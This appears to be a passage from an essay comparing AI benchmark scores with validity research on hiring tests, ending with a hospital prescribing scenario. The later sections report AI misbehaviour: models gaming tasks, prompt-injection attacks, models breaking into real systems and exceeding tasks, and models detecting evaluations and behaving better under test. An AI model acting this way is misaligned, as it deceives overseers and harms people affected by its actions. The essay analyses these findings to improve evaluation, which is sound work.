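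OpenAI's figures also show GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, yet both versions averaged 65 percent on Epoch's tasks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports mostly negative reactions from users. He thinks the new model solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and is good at producing what an AI grader will like. These early reactions are weak evidence because they come from people who chose to post them, but they fit the result on Epoch's hand-graded tasks.

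Results also depend on whether partial success counts. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026, and stronger models have appeared since. A model can meet most of the requirements on most projects and still score close to zero on a measure like this, just as a pilot trainee can do well in most lessons and fail the course.

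### When a person has to use the model

For some jobs, the outcome depends on the model and its user together. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

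When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the loss came from the conversations. People left out important symptoms, and they did not always recognize the right suggestion when a model offered several. A medical exam question supplies every relevant fact in advance, so it does not test whether a model can get those facts from a worried person. The three models are long out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions, but their exam scores would not show whether they do.

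*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases from education, medicine, law and software in which good test results did not lead to useful systems. For example, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests, but in use it missed 67 percent of cases while raising alarms about 18 percent of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for cases with a gap between test results and usefulness, so their examples show how the gap can arise but not how often it does. Some of the cases, including the sepsis program, also involve older kinds of software.

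### How models differ from job applicants

Psychologists estimated the validity of ability tests from tens of thousands of workers. A study of leading AI models might include only 20 models. If such a study found a correlation of .38, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about −.07 to .70.

Even that is too optimistic, because models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they tend to succeed and fail together. The 23 models in Gevers and Daelemans came from only six families. If models within a family are moderately alike (an intraclass correlation of .50), those 23 provide about as much information as 10 unrelated models.

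Some models have also been trained on the test questions. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include published benchmark questions and their answers. This is called *contamination*, and it breaks the condition that the test data be independent of the model. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a benchmark without copying its questions, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching to the SAT. This may improve some real skills, but usually fewer than the score suggests.

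Contamination distorts comparisons most among leading models. Suppose that the gains models get from it vary as much as the leaders' true capability does, and are unrelated to that capability. The correlation between score and true capability is then .71 among the leaders, but .98 among all models if their capability has five times the spread. The problem would hardly show in a study of all models, even though it seriously distorts the choice among the leaders. Keeping test questions private helps, at least until models have taken the test so often that developers can work out what earns a high score.

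Models also change much faster than people do. The US Employment Service could use one test battery for decades because each new group of applicants resembled the last. A study of AI models can take longer than the models stay on the market. Developers replaced both leaders in Epoch's October comparison within about a month. Some findings do last. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, but those results were about how benchmarks relate to each other. The relation between benchmarks and work could change whenever developers change their training methods.

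The most basic difference between research on hiring tests and research on AI benchmarks is the outcome each uses to check scores. Hiring tests can be checked against supervisors' ratings, which have many faults but do describe someone doing a job. Most studies of AI benchmarks check scores against another benchmark. Two benchmarks may agree because both use multiple-choice questions or because developers prepared their models for both. Their scores could therefore correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with useful work.

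Companies that choose AI models have one advantage over the navy. They can give the same past insurance claims to every model they are considering, including those they will reject, so they can measure validity without correcting for range restriction. The wartime air forces also avoided that correction, by training everyone, but at far higher cost.

### The case for a summary index

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that models usually reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. After that, nobody can use it to compare new models, and the next benchmark may be too hard for older models. Epoch can put models from different years on one scale by linking benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses this scale to forecast progress, estimate how fast training methods improve and look for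 sudden accelerations, none of which requires the index to predict performance in any particular job.

A summary score is also more dependable than the individual scores in it. If benchmarks correlated only .20 with each other among leading models, a single benchmark would correlate about .45 with whatever they have in common, while an average of ten would correlate about .85. Luck and contamination on one test matter less when nine others count too. Averaging does not remove contamination that affects all ten in the same way, or reveal a weakness that none of them tests.

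An index compiled by an outside group also makes it harder for developers to advertise a model by publishing only its best results, because the group decides how to combine the benchmarks. Epoch AI converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark, so a buyer can see where a model does unusually well or badly for its overall level.

A company with sixty models to consider can use the index to make a shortlist with little effort. Across such a wide range, the index probably separates good models from poor ones well, and rejecting a capable model does little harm when others are available. Once five similar models are left, their index values are much less informative, and a few hundred of the company's own claims would be a better test.

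## Can one score justify giving an AI system a high-stakes task?

An insurer that picks the wrong model can usually find the mishandled claims and correct them. But if a hospital network lets an AI system approve prescriptions without a pharmacist, a wrong approval can kill a patient, and the most dangerous errors may be too rare to appear in a few hundred test cases.

### Does the same score mean the same performance?

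The hospitals could apply Cleary's test to AI systems. The regression is again Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG, but X is now a model's benchmark score, Y is the percentage of prescriptions the model judges correctly, and G is its developer (0 for one company, 1 for another).

Suppose each benchmark point corresponds to half a point of accuracy on prescriptions, and the second company has trained its models on material that resembles the benchmark, which raises their scores by 6 points without making their prescriptions more accurate. At any given score, its models will be 3 points less accurate than the first company's, so b₂ is −3. If this training raises the scores of its stronger models by more, the gap widens as scores rise and b₃ is also negative.

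G can also stand for the language of the patient's records or the type of user. The same models then appear in both groups, which removes some of the noise from comparing different models.

The test requires measuring an outcome from real work the same way for many models. Suppose models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points of accuracy. A study of ten models from each developer would have about a one in four chance of detecting the 3-point gap. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 44 models from each, and even that assumes that models from the same developer deviate from the line independently.

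Nobody appears to have published the full test for AI systems. Gevers and Daelemans came fairly close when they fitted an equation to five model families and used it to predict the sixth, but the outcomes they predicted were scores on other tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also predicts a benchmark, which was left out of the analysis. It compares predictions from a single index with those from several factors, but does not examine whether one line fits every developer.

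The two models that tie on Epoch's index but did unequally well on its staff's work come from different developers, but one model from each is too few to tell whether the gap reflects the developers or only those two models. Models from the same developer can differ just as much. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 percent on one materials science benchmark but were 18.7 points apart on the harder problems in *FrontierMat* (2026).

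Models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, along with the error rates of the students who took it. Extra reasoning changed which questions the models solved as well as how many, and the pattern varied between model families. A pharmacist who double-checks a model's work only on prescriptions that people find difficult might therefore catch most of one model's errors and few of another's.

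If one developer's models do worse than their scores predict, a buyer can mark those scores down. Marking down job applicants' scores by race or sex would be unlawful in many places and unfair to individuals, but a software company has no comparable complaint. An AI system can still be unfair to groups of patients, however. It could be 97 percent accurate overall while being 98 percent accurate for the nine in ten patients with English records and 88 percent accurate for the rest.

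Mondal and Bhardwaj call this "distributional concealment" and want developers to report results separately for each combination of user, goal and context. One of their cases is a health care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need and left too few Black patients enrolled. That algorithm could have passed Cleary's test if the researchers had used cost as the criterion.

Reporting a separate score for each combination of conditions quickly leaves too few test cases per score. Five kinds of user, four goals and three settings make 60 combinations, so 1,000 test cases leave about 17 for each. A system that is right 88 percent of the time would get all 17 right in about one trial out of nine.

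### Accuracy and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

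Models with similar scores on a lenient measure can differ widely on the consistency measure. When the researchers gave credit for succeeding at least once in repeated tries, 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5 and 100 percent. When they required consistent success, scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. This resembles the difference between maximum and typical performance in supermarket cashiers, and a hospital needs good typical performance.

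Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, so the 85.8 percent does not estimate how well the best models do on easy work in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which matters more for a system that reads scans than for one that reads typed prescriptions.

An accuracy of 97 percent can describe two different systems. If errors occur at random, the system has an 89 percent chance of getting four prescriptions right in a row and a 5 percent chance of getting 100 right in a row. Running it three times on each prescription and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent. If it always fails on the same 3 percent of prescriptions, running it again won't help, but the hospitals may be able to identify those prescriptions and send them to a pharmacist.

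People who do well on hard questions usually do well on easy ones too. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes AI performance, by contrast, as "jagged": models have solved research-level mathematics problems but have also answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with top scores on medical exams will detect a misplaced decimal point in a dose.

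### Capability and conduct

A capable system may still behave badly. For example, if it is denied access to a patient's records, it should leave the prescription for a pharmacist, but it might guess or find a way around the restriction.

The security company Gray Swan compares models on 17 risk measures. One is how often a model games a task, raising its score without doing what the task was for. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about the same as Astra on Epoch's capability index, but its rate was 4.1 percent.

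Good conduct on one measure doesn't guarantee it on another. Gray Swan also tested whether attackers could change a model's behavior by planting instructions in its input. These attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7 percent of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An average of all 17 measures would be compensatory, so a model's strong resistance to attackers could offset a habit of gaming its tasks.

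Behavioral tests can also fail to predict how a model will behave. When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behavior roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to planted instructions. Anthropic later disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of four models that had entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests.

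Anthropic published its assessment of those incidents in September 2026. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to it. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to avoid oversight. Its audits before release had not revealed a problem this serious, and no earlier test had combined mixed evidence about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

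In selection terms, the audit was the predictor and conduct on real systems was the criterion. A few incidents can't show how well such audits predict in general, and Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. But once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could compare models in a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

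How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as these four. In a separate test, for which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 percent. The hospitals cannot tell from either figure how often the model would exceed its authority over prescriptions.

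### When a model suspects a test

Applicants for pilot training know they are taking a test. This is a small problem for a test of ability, because people can't fake an ability they lack, although a draftee can fail on purpose. It is a bigger problem for a test of conduct, because a candidate may be careful only while someone is watching.

AI systems often detect tests too. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the wider research, indicating that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI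 also says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

The effect on a test result depends on how differently the model behaves when it suspects one. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, w its rate of misconduct in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then:

**Observed rate = a w + (1 − a) u**

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluation runs, it will misbehave in about 0.5 percent of them. If it never suspects a test in actual use, it will misbehave in 10 percent of runs, about twenty times the rate measured in the evaluation.

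Counting only the runs in which the model did not suspect a test would leave too little evidence. Just 40 of 1,000 runs would remain, and even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as about 7 percent. Those 40 might also be unusual, for example because they contained nothing tempting enough to look like a test.

The test may still be useful despite the 96 percent figure. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and the result is valid if the model behaves equally well either way. But there is some evidence that suspicion affects behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, and its conduct scores got somewhat worse. The experiment may understate the effect if the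 method left some of the awareness in place.

In about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, that model privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the rate was highest in the tests that mattered most, such as those of whether the model would resist being shut down. An average over all the tests would therefore make the problem look smaller than it is.

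A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, if it decides that nobody real will get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against excusing misconduct on these grounds. In simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

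Newer models have behaved better in such simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either would raise test scores, so we can't tell which is right from more scores on the same kind of test.

More realistic tests might help. UK AISI found that all the models in one of its studies could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to do so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research, and how well they could tell an evaluation from real deployment. The hospitals could make an accuracy test look exactly like work by using real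 past prescriptions. Conduct is harder to test this way, because few past prescriptions would tempt a system to exceed its authority.

### Release decisions with several hurdles

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in *alignment* tests, which examine whether a model acts as people intend. The alignment standard worked as a hurdle, since skill at coding or mathematics could not make up for failing it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the hurdle at the right level, because an unreleased model has no record at work. The navy similarly never learns how its rejected applicants would have dived.

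Anthropic made separate judgments about biological risk, autonomy and misalignment when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the judgment on biological risk and tentatively with the one on misalignment, but disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed an autonomy threshold. He cites METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that a closely related internal model had sped up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

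Mowshowitz also complains that the thresholds depend largely on judgment. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model was still below the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have crossed it. SEPTA had the same difficulty with its running test, because a steady trend does not show where to set the limit.

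Anthropic does not base its claims about overall risk on a single test. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers, among other things, experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and capabilities that could help a model do harm unnoticed, such as keeping secrets.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It considered the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. On this reasoning, a higher capability score weakens the case for trusting a model, even though it would raise the model's score on an index that added capability and safety together.

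The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control. It favors releasing a system in stages, monitoring it in use and requiring repeated authorization. It sees movement in this direction in 2026 work on monitoring deployed systems by NIST, the US standards agency, and in UK AISI's work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hospitals could first let the system advise pharmacists, then let it approve routine refills, deciding at each stage whether its record justifies going further.

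### A thousand copies of one candidate

Suppose the network has 1,000 hospitals with one pharmacist each, and every pharmacist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain dangerous mistake on a given day. If they err independently, the network will average one such mistake a day.

It replaces them with 1,000 copies of an AI system that has the same average failure rate. The copies share a fault that appears only when something reaches every hospital at once, such as a new way of writing doses in the records. On 999 days out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day every copy fails.

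| | 1,000 independent pharmacists | 1,000 copies with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Failures on the worst day | Very rarely more than a few | 1,000 |

If the harm is proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same for both. But a hospital can call in help when one pharmacy fails and not when they all do, so the harm may grow faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square of the number of failures in a day, the expected harm from the copies is about 500 times as great.

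Even a weak link between failures matters. If n is the number of copies, p the chance that each one fails and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two, then:

**Variance of the number of failures = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]**

With 1,000 copies and a ρ of only .01, the variance is 11 times what it would be if the copies failed independently. A benchmark score helps estimate p but gives no information about ρ.

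The new dose format is an extreme example. If a rare combination of drugs triggers the fault instead, hospitals will encounter it at different times, so the failures will be spread out much like the pharmacists' mistakes. Deliberate attacks are closer to the extreme case, because an instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

Buying from several developers may help less than the hospitals expect. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports that all 60 models tested got the same 15 exam questions wrong. If each model had even a 30 percent chance of answering a given question correctly, and the models erred independently, the chance of all 60 getting it wrong would be less than one in a billion. The exam's design may explain some of this, since most of the 15 questions asked for the best answer instead of an objectively correct one.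 *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with people's in psychology experiments, also finds that leading models tend to have trouble with the same experiments.

A second model is a weaker check if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose two models each wrongly approve 1 percent of prescriptions, and a hospital requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, both wrongly approve only 1 prescription in 10,000. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, both wrongly approve 50 in 10,000.

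One great advantage of AI systems over people is that test results for one copy apply to every copy of the same version. If a system makes no dangerous errors in about 3,000 trials, the hospitals can be 95 percent confident that every copy's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, whereas a pharmacist's clean record applies only to that pharmacist. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials, which is impossible for a person but may be feasible for software.

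The trials have to resemble the real work, though. If none of them includes the new dose format, even 3 million successes are no evidence of how the system will handle it. Updating the model also makes the old results less reliable, because the new version may have faults that the old one lacked.

Once someone notices the fault, the hospitals could also withdraw every copy at once or repair them all with one update. In the incidents that developers and UK AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies handles 200 prescriptions a day and, after an update, wrongly approves 1 in 10,000. Together they would make 600 wrong approvals in 30 days, while a single pharmacist with the same fault would probably make one or none. The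 hospitals would also need enough trained pharmacists to take over on the day they switched the system off.
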